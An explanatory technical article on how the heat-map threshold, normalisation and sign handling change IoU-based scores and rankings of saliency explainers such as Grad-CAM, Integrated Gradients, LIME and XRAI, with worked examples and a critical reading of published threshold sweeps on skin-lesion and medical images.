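# How the heat-map threshold affects the scoring and ranking of saliency explanations

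## From heat map to mask: where the threshold enters

A saliency explanation shows which parts of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes a photograph and gives a score to each of a set of classes, such as "duck" or "truck". A separate procedure, the explainer, then gives every pixel a number for its importance to one of those scores. These numbers form a heat map, which software usually displays in colour over the photograph.

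Researchers have published dozens of explainers, and their heat maps often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six explainers in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers therefore try to score explainers, often by comparing each heat map with a hand-drawn outline of the object. Because the outline has only two values, inside and outside, while the heat map has a continuous range, many scores first convert the heat map to a mask of the pixels with a value of at least a threshold t. The evaluator chooses t, and changing it can change which explainer ranks first.

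The evaluator decides how to handle negative values in the heat map, rescales it, and applies the threshold t to produce a mask. The evaluator then compares the mask with the annotation, averages the result over many images, and ranks the explainers by their averages. The handling of negative values and the rescaling both affect which pixels a given t keeps in the mask.

### The explainers

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping, or CAM. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces a stack of small grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. CAM adds these grids together, weighting each by its contribution to the class score, but it works only on networks with a particular final layer. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name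 that takes the weights from gradients instead, and so applies to many more networks. A gradient measures how much the class score changes with a small change in a value. Both methods produce coarse maps, often 14 by 14 cells, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, with a finer gradient map to recover detail such as a cat's stripes.

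Integrated Gradients works on individual pixels, adding up the gradients along a straight line from a reference image, often plain black, to the real one. LIME perturbs patches of the image many times and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output, which gives each patch one weight. *XRAI* (2019) introduced an explainer of the same name, which divides the image into segments and selects them in order of their Integrated Gradients attribution per unit of area.

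Fong and Vedaldi (2017) introduced learned perturbation masks in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. An optimiser searches for the smallest region that, when blurred, makes the class score drop sharply. Despite its name, the resulting "mask" holds values anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is a heat map in the sense used here and needs a threshold before it can be compared with an outline.

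### Negative values and normalisation

Several explainers produce negative values, which mark evidence against the class. Grad-CAM sets them to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that these pixels probably belong to other categories in the image, and report worse localisation without this step. An evaluator can also take absolute values, so that strong evidence against the class counts as much as strong evidence for it, or keep the signs and rescale the values as they are.

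Rescaling is necessary because raw values differ greatly from image to image. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, a study of how well classifiers trained without any location labels can find objects, describe two versions, both applied to each image separately. With s(i) for the value at pixel i:

Max normalisation: s′(i) = s(i) / max s

Min-max normalisation: s′(i) = (s(i) − min s) / (max s − min s)

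Four pixels with raw values 4, 5, 6 and 10 become 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1 under max normalisation, and a threshold of 0.5 keeps three of them. Under min-max normalisation they become 0, 0.17, 0.33 and 1, and the same threshold keeps one. So a paper must state the normalisation as well as t to fully specify its mask. Choe and colleagues found a mismatch in CutMix, a training technique in their comparison. The paper uses max normalisation and the released code uses min-max, both with a threshold of 0.15.

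The treatment of signs matters just as much. Suppose three pixels have the values −1, 0 and 1, and the evaluator uses min-max normalisation with t = 0.5. If the evaluator first sets negative values to zero, only the last pixel enters the mask. If it takes absolute values, the first and last enter. If it keeps the signs, the middle pixel is normalised to exactly 0.5 and enters along with the last, although the explainer gave it no importance.

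### Comparing the mask with the annotation

Write M for the mask and G for the ground-truth mask, the region that the annotator marked. Intersection over union divides the area that the two share by the area that either covers:

IoU = |M ∩ G| / |M ∪ G|

It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The Dice score uses the same ingredients:

Dice = 2 |M ∩ G| / (|M| + |G|)

IoU and Dice rank masks the same way on any single image, because Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Their averages over many images can still rank explainers differently.

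The rest of this section uses an example heat map of ten pixels, with normalised values 1.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. The object covers the five pixels with values 1.0, 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. At t = 0.5 the mask holds three pixels, two on the object and one (0.6) on the background. Mask and object together cover six pixels, so IoU is 2/6, or 0.33, and Dice is 4/8, or 0.5.

Outlines are expensive to draw, and many datasets have only rectangular boxes. Here the evaluator thresholds the heat map, fits a box round the highlighted region and compares that box with the annotated one. Zhou and colleagues kept values above 20% of the maximum and drew the box round the largest connected region; Selvaraju and colleagues did the same at 15%. Box accuracy is then the share of images on which the two boxes overlap well enough:

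BoxAcc(t, δ) = (number of images with box IoU ≥ δ) / (number of images)

The formula contains two cut-offs, and both are often set to 0.5. The heat-map threshold t applies to pixel values and determines the shape of the predicted box. The IoU acceptance level δ is then applied to the overlap between the predicted and annotated boxes to decide whether the prediction counts as correct. If the annotated box measures 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted one is an 80 by 80 square inside it, their IoU is 0.64, so the same heat map and mask produce a success at δ = 0.5 and a failure at δ = 0.7. Papers sometimes use "threshold" for both cut-offs. Fong and Vedaldi describe three ways of thresholding a heat map and then, in the same paragraph, give "a threshold of 0.5" for IoU, which is δ.

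The older version of box accuracy used for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, counts an image as correct only if the classifier also names the right class, so it measures classification and localization together. Choe and colleagues remove the classification part by always using the heat map for the true class. Their revised score also accepts the best-matching box when a mask has several separate pieces, and averages the results for δ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

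### Rules for setting the threshold

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, such as the cuts at 15% and 20% of the maximum. Other rules compute t from each heat map or choose it using annotated images. The table applies these rules to the ten-pixel example, where N is the number of pixels.

| Rule | How it sets t | Setting in the example | Pixels kept | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | t = c for every heat map | c = 0.5 | 3 | 0.33 |
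| Top-k | t = value of the pixel at rank k × N, counting from the highest | k = 20% | 2 | 0.40 |
| Share of energy | highest t at which Σ s(i) over the kept pixels ≥ α × Σ s(i) over all pixels | α = 80% | 4 | 0.50 |
| Multiple of the mean | t = α × mean of s | α = 1, so t = 0.36 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Otsu's rule | t that maximises w₀ × w₁ × (μ₀ − μ₁)² | none needed | 3 | 0.33 |
| Tuned on held-out data | t with the best average score on separate annotated images | depends on those images | – | – |
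| Oracle | t with the best average score on the test images themselves | t = 0.2 | 6 | 0.83 |

The top-k rule fixes the size of the mask regardless of the heat map's values. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) applies a version that keeps a fixed percentage of the image, alongside thresholds set at a fixed value and at a multiple of the mean. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, run the rule at ten settings, from the top 1% of pixels to the whole image.

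An energy rule keeps the highest-valued pixels until they hold a required share of the heat map's energy, meaning the sum of its values. A concentrated heat map therefore gets a smaller mask than a spread-out one. A threshold set at a multiple of the mean also adapts to the heat map, but it doesn't fix the share of the image or of the energy kept.

Otsu's rule, a standard tool from image processing, tries every possible split of the histogram of values into a low group and a high group, and picks the split that separates them best. In the formula, w₀ and w₁ are the shares of pixels in the two groups, and μ₀ and μ₁ are their mean values. The rule has no settings, but it uses no information about the object. In the example, it places the threshold between 0.6 and 0.4, which leaves out three of the object's five pixels.

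Tuning on held-out data can be combined with most of the other rules. Fong and Vedaldi did this for fixed values, energy shares and multiples of the mean, searching a grid of settings for each explainer. The best fixed thresholds were 0.10 for their learned masks, 0.25 for plain gradients and 0.30 for Grad-CAM. None of the six explainers they tuned had a best fixed threshold above 0.30, so the usual 0.5 would have been a poor choice for all of them, at least for drawing boxes on ImageNet photographs.

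The oracle threshold is the single value of t that gives an explainer its best score on the test images, judged against their annotations. Choe and colleagues report box accuracy this way, as the maximum over t for each explainer. This shows how well the heat maps could score with an ideal threshold, but computing it requires the annotations as well as the heat maps.

### Scores on the heat map itself

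Karagoz and colleagues call a score hard if it works on the thresholded mask and soft if it works on the heat-map values. Not every location score needs a mask. The pointing game, from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, asks whether the highest pixel lies inside the object, and an explainer's score is its share of hits. The energy-based pointing game, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, asks what share of the heat map's total value lies inside:

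Energy inside = Σ s(i) over pixels in G / Σ s(i) over all pixels

In the ten-pixel example, the first score is a hit and the second is 2.8/3.6, or 0.78. Neither uses the threshold t, but the energy version still depends on the earlier steps. Adding 0.1 to every pixel, which leaves the pattern unchanged, lowers its score to 0.72.

All of these scores, hard or soft, measure whether the heat map falls on the annotated object (localisation). Whether it picks out what the model relied on (faithfulness) is a separate property, because a model may rely on something outside the object. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's photographs, the class was "chocolate sauce" and their learned mask highlighted a spoon. When they perturbed the image by hand, disturbing the spoon lowered the class score more than disturbing the jar of sauce did, probably because spoons are common in the ImageNet pictures of that class.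 A heat map centred on the spoon would score badly against an outline of the jar, even though it would correctly show what the model relied on.

Choe and colleagues generalize the argument. If water is a stronger sign of "duck" than a duck's feet are, then a heat map with exactly the right probabilities ranks the water above the feet, and no threshold t can include the feet without also including the water. Karagoz and colleagues therefore do not treat a high overlap score as proof of faithfulness.

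### From scores to a ranking

Finally, the evaluator averages each explainer's score over the test images and sorts the averages. For example, *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) ran seven explainers on 500 photographs of skin lesions, each with a lesion mask. This gives seven averages and one ranking for every value of t.

To say how far two such rankings agree, researchers often use Kendall's tau. (Many papers also write the heat-map threshold as the Greek letter τ, tau, which has nothing to do with it.) The measure looks at every pair of explainers and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order:

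Kendall's tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Suppose the order is A, B, C at one threshold and B, A, C at another. Of the three pairs, only A and B have changed places, and both still rank above C, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. If the second order were C, B, A, all three pairs would be reversed and tau would be −1.

With three explainers and no ties, tau can take only four values, and swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.33. With seven explainers there are 21 pairs, and the same swap lowers tau only to 0.90. Tau also doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, so swapping two nearly tied neighbours lowers it as much as swapping two whose scores were far apart.

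## Why one threshold can reorder explainers

Changing the threshold t can make two explainers swap places in a ranking even though their heat maps stay the same. The threshold sets the size of each mask, and IoU depends heavily on size. The same t can give one explainer a mask that is far too small and another a mask that is slightly too large.

### Mask size puts a ceiling on IoU

Let a be the area of the mask and g the area of the object. Their overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two areas, and the region they cover together cannot be smaller than the larger one. Therefore

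IoU ≤ min(a, g) / max(a, g)

If the object covers 20 pixels, a 5-pixel mask can have an IoU of at most 0.25, even if all five pixels are on the object. An 80-pixel mask has the same maximum, even if it covers the whole object. The maximum Dice score is 2 × min(a, g) / (a + g), where a is the mask's area and g is the object's, which gives 0.4 for both masks.

At t = 0.5, an explainer with a few very high values and many low ones gets a small mask, and one whose values cluster near the top gets a large mask. A fixed threshold therefore favours the explainer whose values produce masks of about the object's size, so the score depends on the spread of the values as well as their location in the image.

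*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024), a study of how people read heat maps, separates the two ways of missing the right size. It measures the share of the object that the mask covers (r) and the share of the mask that lies on the object (p). IoU combines them:

IoU = 1 / (1/p + 1/r − 1)

A mask that is too small can have perfect precision but must have low recall, and the reverse holds for one that is too large. Raising the threshold never increases recall, because it only removes pixels from the mask, but it usually increases precision.

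*A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) shows the threshold's effect on a radar image. A threshold of 45% of the heat map's maximum gave a satisfactory bounding box. At 30% the box included too much background, and at higher settings it covered only part of the object. The best of three thresholds differed from one image to another.

An evaluator can remove the effect of mask size by fixing it. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which explains classifiers of disturbances in electrical power signals, makes each mask exactly as long as the annotated disturbance, so every explainer can reach an IoU of 1. But when the disturbance fills most of the signal, even a poor explainer scores well. If the mask and the disturbance each cover 90 of 100 samples, they share at least 80, so IoU is at least 0.8.

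*Cascade Learning Localises Discriminant Features in Visual Scene Classification* (2023) instead uses a top-k rule, which makes its masks equal in size but not necessarily the size of the object. If the masks cover 20% of an image and the object covers 5%, no explainer can score above 0.25. According to *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021), matching the mask's size to the object's doesn't settle the choice either. That paper kept 247 pixels in one example, the size of the main object, but called even this number arbitrary and found that IoU varied greatly with the number kept.

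### A worked example with two heat maps

Take an image of 100 pixels in which the object covers 20.

- Map A gives 5 object pixels the value 1.0. It gives 0.3 to 13 other object pixels and 2 background pixels. The rest are 0.
- Map B gives 1 object pixel the value 1.0, 15 object pixels 0.8 and 16 background pixels 0.6. The rest are 0.

Both maps already run from 0 to 1, so min-max normalisation doesn't change them. For t above 0, map A produces only two masks. Up to t = 0.3, the mask has 20 pixels, 18 of them on the object, so IoU is 18/22, or 0.82. Above 0.3, only the 5 highest-valued pixels remain, so IoU is 5/20, or 0.25.

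Map B can produce three masks. Up to t = 0.6, its mask has 32 pixels, half of them on the object, which gives an IoU of 16/36, or 0.44. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the background pixels drop out and IoU rises to 16/20, or 0.80. Above 0.8, a single pixel remains and IoU is 0.05.

| Rule | Pixels kept, A | Pixels kept, B | IoU, A | IoU, B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.2 | 20 | 32 | 0.82 | 0.44 | A |
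| t = 0.5 | 5 | 32 | 0.25 | 0.44 | B |
| t = 0.7 | 5 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.80 | B |
| Top 20 pixels | 20 | 20 | 0.82 | 0.67 | A |
| Mean of the map | 20 | 32 | 0.82 | 0.44 | A |
| Otsu's rule | 5 | 32 | 0.25 | 0.44 | B |
| Best t for each map | 20 | 16 | 0.82 | 0.80 | A |
| Area under the IoU curve, t from 0 to 1 | – | – | 0.42 | 0.44 | B |

Each map wins under four of the eight rules.

The top-20 rule has to break a tie in map B, where 16 pixels share the value 0.6 and only 4 of them can be kept. All 16 are background, so the choice doesn't matter. Thresholding at the mean keeps every non-zero pixel in both maps, because the mean is only 0.095 for map A and 0.226 for map B. Otsu's rule splits map A between 1.0 and 0.3, because the between-class variance, which it maximises, is 0.043 for that split and 0.036 for a split between 0.3 and 0. It splits map B between 0.6 and 0.

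An IoU curve plots IoU against t, and the area under it multiplies each mask's IoU by the range of thresholds that produce that mask:

Area, A = 0.3 × 0.82 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.42

Area, B = 0.6 × 0.44 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.44

Aksoy estimates such an area from 19 evenly spaced thresholds between 0.05 and 0.95. On that grid B also wins, by 0.42 to 0.38.

At t = 0.5, A scores lower than B even though A's mask contains no background. The mask has only 5 pixels, so its score of 0.25 is the highest its size allows. Half of B's mask is background, but the mask is closer to the object in size and scores higher. With the best t for each map, A leads by only 0.02, whereas it leads by 0.37 at t = 0.2 and trails by 0.55 at t = 0.7.

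The two IoU curves cross twice. A scores higher up to t = 0.3, B from 0.3 to 0.8, and A again above 0.8, where A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.05. Trying a second threshold is therefore a weak check on a ranking. An evaluator who tried 0.5 and 0.7 would rank B first both times, while one who tried 0.2 and 0.9 would rank A first both times.

Real heat maps differ in the same way. Choe and colleagues compared CAM with two techniques that change how the classifier is trained so that its heat map covers more of the object. Hide-and-Seek (HaS) hides random patches of the training images, and ACoL adds a second branch that must recognise the object after the first branch's strongest regions are removed. On a photograph of a duck, CAM's high values were on the face, while those of HaS and ACoL spread over the body. The best IoU scores differed much less than the maps did. A wider spread can therefore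 raise a map's score at a fixed t without raising its score at its own best t. *Rethinking Localization Map* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2020) also reports IoU curves that peak at different thresholds on its test images, at about 0.15 for CAM and 0.25 for ACoL.

### Rescaling without changing the pixel order

Taking the square root of every value in both maps raises 0.3 to 0.55 in map A, and 0.8 to 0.89 and 0.6 to 0.77 in map B. The values 0 and 1 don't change, and neither does the order of the pixels from most to least important.

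At t = 0.5, map A now wins instead of B. It keeps 20 pixels and scores 0.82, while B stays at 0.44. A now also wins on area under the curve (0.56 against 0.45) and under Otsu's rule (0.82 against 0.44). At t = 0.7, B still wins, but its score falls from 0.80 to 0.44. Squaring the original values has the opposite effect. Map A's value of 0.3 becomes 0.09, so at t = 0.2 its IoU drops to 0.25 and B wins.

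The reason is simple. If f is any strictly increasing function, then f(s) ≥ f(t) exactly when s ≥ t. Rescaling a heat map with f therefore produces the same set of possible masks, but each mask now belongs to a different range of thresholds. Whether a rule is affected depends on how it picks from that set:

- The top-k rule picks by rank, so it always returns the same mask (provided that it breaks ties in the same way).
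- The best t for a single map picks the mask with the highest IoU, and that mask is still available. In the example, the result stays at 0.82 to 0.80.
- A fixed t picks by value and can return a different mask.
- The area under the IoU curve uses every mask but weights each by its range of thresholds. The square root raises the weight of map A's 20-pixel mask from 0.30 to 0.55.

The mean and Otsu's rule also depend on the heat map's values. The mean returns the same masks in this example, but rescaling the values can change its mask in other cases. In the ten-pixel heat map of the previous section, it kept 4 pixels and gave an IoU of 0.50. If we take the square root of each value, it keeps 5 pixels and the IoU rises to 0.67.

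Linear rescaling, which multiplies all values by a positive number or adds a constant, does not affect any of these rules if min-max normalisation follows, because normalisation cancels the change. Square roots, logarithms and other curved functions cause problems because they stretch some parts of the range more than others.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, compared trained models with a baseline heat map that ignores the photograph, a round Gaussian bump in the centre of the image. Its value at distance d from the centre is exp(−d² / 2σ²), where σ sets the width. They note that σ does not affect their best-threshold score. Multiplying σ by √2 takes the square root of every value, so thresholding can still produce the same set of discs. At a fixed threshold t, the wider bump would give a larger disc and a different score.

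Researchers disagree about whether a score should depend on how a heat map's values are scaled. Choe and colleagues argue that it should not, and that evaluation should measure how well the map separates object from background. Huang and Liu (2024), in *Guided AbsoluteGrad*, criticise deletion and insertion scores for ignoring scaling. These scores track the class score as pixels are removed or restored in order of importance, so they depend only on the order of the pixels. Huang and Liu describe two Gaussian heat maps with the same centre, one narrow and one wide. Both receive the same deletion and insertion scores, although the wide one puts more of its total value outside the important region. Huang and Liu count this as visual noise and propose a score that penalises it.

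Both positions are reasonable for different uses. If people will look at the heat map in colour, the spread of values affects what they see. If the evaluator wants to know whether the explainer ranks object pixels above background pixels, the spread is irrelevant, but a fixed t still makes the score depend on it. A rule that ignores scale can still favour one explainer. In the example, A wins with the top 20 pixels, but with the top 16, B scores 0.80 and A scores between 0.64 and 0.80, depending on how the evaluator breaks ties at 0.3.

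### The effect of one extreme pixel

Min-max normalisation itself can change the scale from one heat map to the next, because it takes both ends of the range from single pixels. A threshold t on the normalised map corresponds to this cut on the raw values:

raw cut = min + t × (max − min)

Suppose map B's top pixel had a raw value of 2.0 instead of 1.0, and the other 99 pixels were unchanged. The cut for t = 0.5 rises from 0.5 to 1.0, and only that pixel passes. B's IoU falls from 0.44 to 0.05, below A's 0.25, so A now ranks higher.

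A very low pixel has the opposite effect. Suppose one background pixel in map A had the value −0.5 instead of 0. At t = 0.5, the raw cut falls to 0.25 and the pixels at 0.3 enter the mask. A's IoU rises from 0.25 to 0.82, which puts A first. At t = 0.2, the cut falls to −0.2 and the mask covers every pixel except the low one. A's IoU drops from 0.82 to 0.20, which puts A last.

Raising a map's maximum by one unit raises the cut by t, and lowering its minimum by one unit lowers the cut by 1 − t. The two have equal influence at t = 0.5, but at t = 0.2, a common setting for CAM, the minimum has four times as much influence as the maximum. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* sets the threshold halfway between a map's lowest and highest values. This is the same as t = 0.5 after min-max normalisation, so it also depends on just two pixels.

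*Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence for the low end. In some of its heat maps, a small region of exceptionally low values raised the rest of the normalised map until the mask covered almost the whole image. With HaS on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, localisation failed for almost every image whose lowest raw value was below −0.07. Max normalisation avoided much of this problem.

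Bae, Noh and Kim (2020), in *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, addressed heat maps in which a few pixels have extremely high values, so that a threshold set as a share of the maximum leaves only a small region. In their example, a sharply peaked heat map kept 23% of its pixels and a flatter one kept 40%. When the threshold was a share of the 90th percentile instead of the maximum, both kept about 35%. This doesn't help with extreme minima, however. On CUB, Kim and colleagues found that the percentile version did worse than min-max normalisation for all six training methods they compared.

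The same experiments show that the ranking can still change when each method gets its best t. Kim and colleagues chose the best threshold for each method, but applied it to the whole dataset, as benchmarks normally do. With min-max normalisation, CAM beat HaS on CUB by 61.13 to 60.58, averaged over three network designs. With max normalisation, HaS beat CAM by 65.37 to 62.37, even though both normalisations preserve the order of pixels within every heat map.

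The ranking could change because the difference between the two normalisations varies from image to image. A new t could correct for a difference that was the same on every image, but an image with a very low minimum needs a large correction and an ordinary image needs almost none, so no single t suits both. Using the best t therefore removes the effect of rescaling only if the same function applies to every image, or if the evaluator picks a separate t for each image. Top-k is unaffected by rescaling even when the function varies between images.

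### When the ranking cannot change

If one explainer's IoU curve lies above another's at every t, no shared fixed threshold can reverse their order. The explainer with the higher curve also scores higher on area under the curve and peak IoU. Applying the same increasing function to all heat maps doesn't change these rankings, because it moves both curves along the t axis in the same way. For a ranking over many images, the condition applies to the average curves, so the order may still be reversed on individual images.

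*CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* (2024) comes close to such a case. It tested t from 0.4 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and reports that heat maps built with Tucker decomposition (a matrix-like factorisation) matched the object better than two EigenCAM baselines for every pretrained model it used. It left out thresholds below 0.4 as irrelevant for segmentation. This leaves a gap, because the best fixed thresholds that Fong and Vedaldi found for drawing boxes were all 0.30 or lower, and curves that do not cross above 0.4 could still cross below it.

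The guarantee also fails when each heat map gets its own threshold. Take a third map, C, with 1 object pixel at 1.0, 15 object pixels at 0.3 and the rest at 0. Its IoU is 0.80 up to t = 0.3 and 0.05 above that, so map A, with 0.82 and 0.25, is ahead at every t above 0. But Otsu's rule splits map C between 0.3 and 0 and keeps 16 pixels, while it keeps only 5 in map A, so C scores 0.80 and A scores 0.25. To rule out a reversal under an adaptive threshold, an evaluator has to compare the scores at the thresholds the rule picks. Under the top-k rule, the ranking can't reverse if one explainer stays ahead at every k.

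## Controlled sweeps of the threshold against annotated masks

A controlled sweep changes only the threshold and keeps the model, images, heat maps and annotations fixed, so any change in the ranking must come from the threshold. Aksoy swept values of t on photographs of skin, and Karagoz and colleagues swept top-k levels on synthetic and medical images. Rankings depended on the threshold in Aksoy's sweep, and they also changed when Karagoz and colleagues moved from heat-map values to masks. But some of the most striking figures in both papers don't measure changes in the ranking of the explainers.

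### Nineteen thresholds on skin lesions

Aksoy's study, a single-author preprint from September 2025, uses HAM10000. This public collection contains 10,015 magnified photographs of skin lesions, with an outline of each lesion. Aksoy fine-tuned ResNet-18, a small image classifier, to separate melanoma from other lesions. The model correctly classified 91.75% of the test images but only 60% of the melanomas. The sweep uses 500 photographs, made up of all 167 melanomas from the test set and 333 other lesions picked at random.

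The seven explainers are XRAI, LIME, Grad-CAM and four versions of Integrated Gradients (IG). Vanilla IG is the original method. SmoothGrad IG averages IG's results over noisy copies of the image, and Blur IG and Guided IG follow different paths from the reference image to the real one. The table gives each explainer's mean IoU at three of the 19 thresholds and the area under its IoU curve, which Aksoy calls AUC-IoU, with ranks in brackets.

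| Explainer | IoU at t = 0.3 | IoU at t = 0.5 | IoU at t = 0.7 | AUC-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.2784 (1) | 0.2331 (1) | 0.1483 (2) | 0.1844 (1) |
| LIME | 0.1565 (4) | 0.1565 (2) | 0.1565 (1) | 0.1409 (2) |
| SmoothGrad IG | 0.1980 (2) | 0.1095 (4) | 0.0536 (4) | 0.1172 (3) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1856 (3) | 0.1266 (3) | 0.0671 (3) | 0.1146 (4) |
| Blur IG | 0.1425 (6) | 0.0785 (6) | 0.0467 (5) | 0.0979 (5) |
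| Guided IG | 0.1508 (5) | 0.0788 (5) | 0.0412 (6) | 0.0968 (6) |
| Vanilla IG | 0.0904 (7) | 0.0422 (7) | 0.0200 (7) | 0.0606 (7) |

LIME climbs from fourth to second to first, although its own score stays the same, because the other explainers' scores fall below it. XRAI leads at 0.3 and 0.5 and comes second at 0.7. Kendall's tau is 0.71 between the rankings at 0.3 and 0.5, 0.81 between those at 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.52 between those at 0.3 and 0.7. (The tau values are arithmetic from the table, not figures from the paper.)

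A tau of 0.52 means five of the 21 pairs changed order. Three of the five involve LIME, which overtakes SmoothGrad IG, Grad-CAM and XRAI. The other two are Grad-CAM against SmoothGrad IG, and Blur IG against Guided IG. Aksoy found no significant difference in AUC-IoU within either pair (p = 0.156 and p = 0.075), and at t = 0.5, Guided IG leads Blur IG by only 0.0003. Without LIME, tau between the rankings at t = 0.3 and t = 0.7 rises to 0.73.

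The change of leader is also uncertain. At t = 0.7, LIME leads XRAI by only 0.0082, and Aksoy did not test this gap for significance, because the pairwise tests covered only AUC-IoU. For comparison, the 95% confidence interval for XRAI's mean AUC-IoU is ±0.0100. XRAI is still well ahead at the usual threshold of 0.5, and linear interpolation between its scores at 0.5 and 0.7 puts it below LIME from about t = 0.68.

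### Why LIME's score stays constant

Aksoy attributes LIME's constant IoU to its use of image patches, or superpixels, but patches alone can't explain it. In *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Visual Explainability Methods for Image Classification*, a bachelor thesis that compares LIME with Grad-CAM, Keak (2026) notes that 100 patches give 100 output values. We would expect some of those values to fall between 0.3 and 0.7 after rescaling, and raising t across that range would remove their patches from the mask. XRAI also works on whole regions, yet its IoU drops by almost half over the same range.

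We would expect a constant IoU from a heat map with only two values, which is already a mask. LIME can be displayed in this form by keeping a set number of its highest-weighted patches, and Keak shows the top five. Aksoy probably scored such a map, although the paper does not say so.

If that is right, the size of LIME's mask depended on the number of patches kept, not on t, and the sweep compared LIME's fixed mask with six explainers whose masks changed with the threshold. Keeping a different number of patches would have changed LIME's constant score and moved the points at which the other explainers fall below it. Three of the five reversals, including the only change of leader, would therefore depend on the number of patches, which the sweep did not vary.

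### How to read AUC-IoU

Aksoy defines the score as an integral over the range of thresholds:

AUC-IoU = ∫ IoU(t) dt, from t = 0.05 to t = 0.95

The threshold range is 0.9 wide and the formula does not divide by that width, so an explainer with the same IoU at every threshold gets an AUC-IoU of 0.9 times that IoU. Even a perfect map can't score above 0.9. For LIME, 0.9 × 0.1565 = 0.1409, which matches the value in the table.

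The missing division doesn't affect the AUC-IoU ranking, because it would raise all seven scores by the same factor. It does affect Aksoy's comparison between AUC-IoU and single thresholds, which uses this formula:

Relative difference = (AUC-IoU − IoU(t)) / IoU(t)

The paper reports a relative difference of −10.0% for LIME at all three thresholds and marks it as highly significant. But any constant curve gives −10%, because its AUC-IoU is 0.9 times its IoU. Grad-CAM's reported difference at t = 0.5 is similar, at −9.5%. Dividing its AUC-IoU by 0.9 gives an average IoU of 0.1273 over the whole range, almost the same as its IoU of 0.1266 at that threshold.

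The paper's claim that the choice of threshold can alter rankings "by over 200 percentage points" also rests on the relative difference. The figure comes from Vanilla IG, whose AUC-IoU is 32.9% below its IoU at t = 0.3 and 202.7% above its IoU at t = 0.7, a swing of 235.6 percentage points. This swing compares Vanilla IG only with itself, and its ranking does not change, since it is last in every column of the table. The percentage is so large mainly because Vanilla IG's IoU at t = 0.7 is only 0.02. Between t = 0.3 and t = 0.7, XRAI's IoU falls by 0.130, while Vanilla IG's falls by only 0.070.

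Aksoy also misreads the sign of the difference in one passage, taking negative values at low thresholds to mean that low thresholds penalise gradient methods. A negative value means that the IoU at that threshold is higher than the AUC-IoU, so low thresholds favour these methods, as the paper's discussion section correctly states.

The data give limited support to Aksoy's conclusion that many published comparisons may reflect the choice of threshold more than the quality of the explainers. The AUC-IoU ranking differs from the ranking at t = 0.5 in only two pairs, the same two in which Aksoy found no significant difference, so using only t = 0.5 on these images would have led to much the same conclusions. The AUC-IoU ranking differs more from the ranking at t = 0.3, because SmoothGrad IG and Grad-CAM both beat LIME at that threshold but lose to it on AUC-IoU.

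### Lesion size and a missing baseline

Aksoy also reports AUC-IoU separately for small, medium and large lesions, and lesion size changes the ranking of explainers more than the threshold does. From small to large lesions, Blur IG falls from second to sixth and Grad-CAM rises from sixth to third. Kendall's tau between the small-lesion and large-lesion rankings is 0.24 (again calculated from the paper's means), compared with 0.52 between the rankings at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7. XRAI leads in all three groups, but its score rises from 0.106 on small lesions to 0.254 on large ones. Scores averaged over thresholds therefore still depend strongly on object size, and a dataset with more small lesions would give a different ranking.

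The size groups also let us compare the scores with that of a trivial mask covering the whole photograph. Aksoy counts a lesion as large if it has at least 84,880 pixels in a 768 by 768 outline image, or 14.4% of the area, so the trivial mask has an IoU of at least 0.144 on a large lesion. An explainer that produced this mask at every threshold would have an AUC-IoU of at least 0.9 × 0.144, or 0.130. On large lesions, Vanilla IG (0.087), Blur IG (0.096) and Guided IG (0.121) all score below that, so their order is weak evidence of which one locates lesions better.

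### Soft and hard scores on four datasets

Karagoz and colleagues varied more parts of the evaluation. They trained one network for each of four datasets:

- 2D pictures of circles, squares and triangles
- 3D volumes containing spheres, cubes and pyramids
- BRISC2025, a set of brain MRI slices
- MosMed, a set of chest CT scans, some with signs of COVID-19

After looking at the heat maps of 15 explainers, they chose four that behave differently: Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, and Saliency, which takes the absolute gradient at each pixel.

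The ranking uses four scores, each in a hard and a soft version: IoU, the pointing game, the energy-based pointing game and the Hausdorff distance. The hard versions use the top 10% of pixels. The hard Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from a point in either region to the nearest point of the other. To combine scores with different units, Karagoz and colleagues converted each one to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and took the mean of the four.

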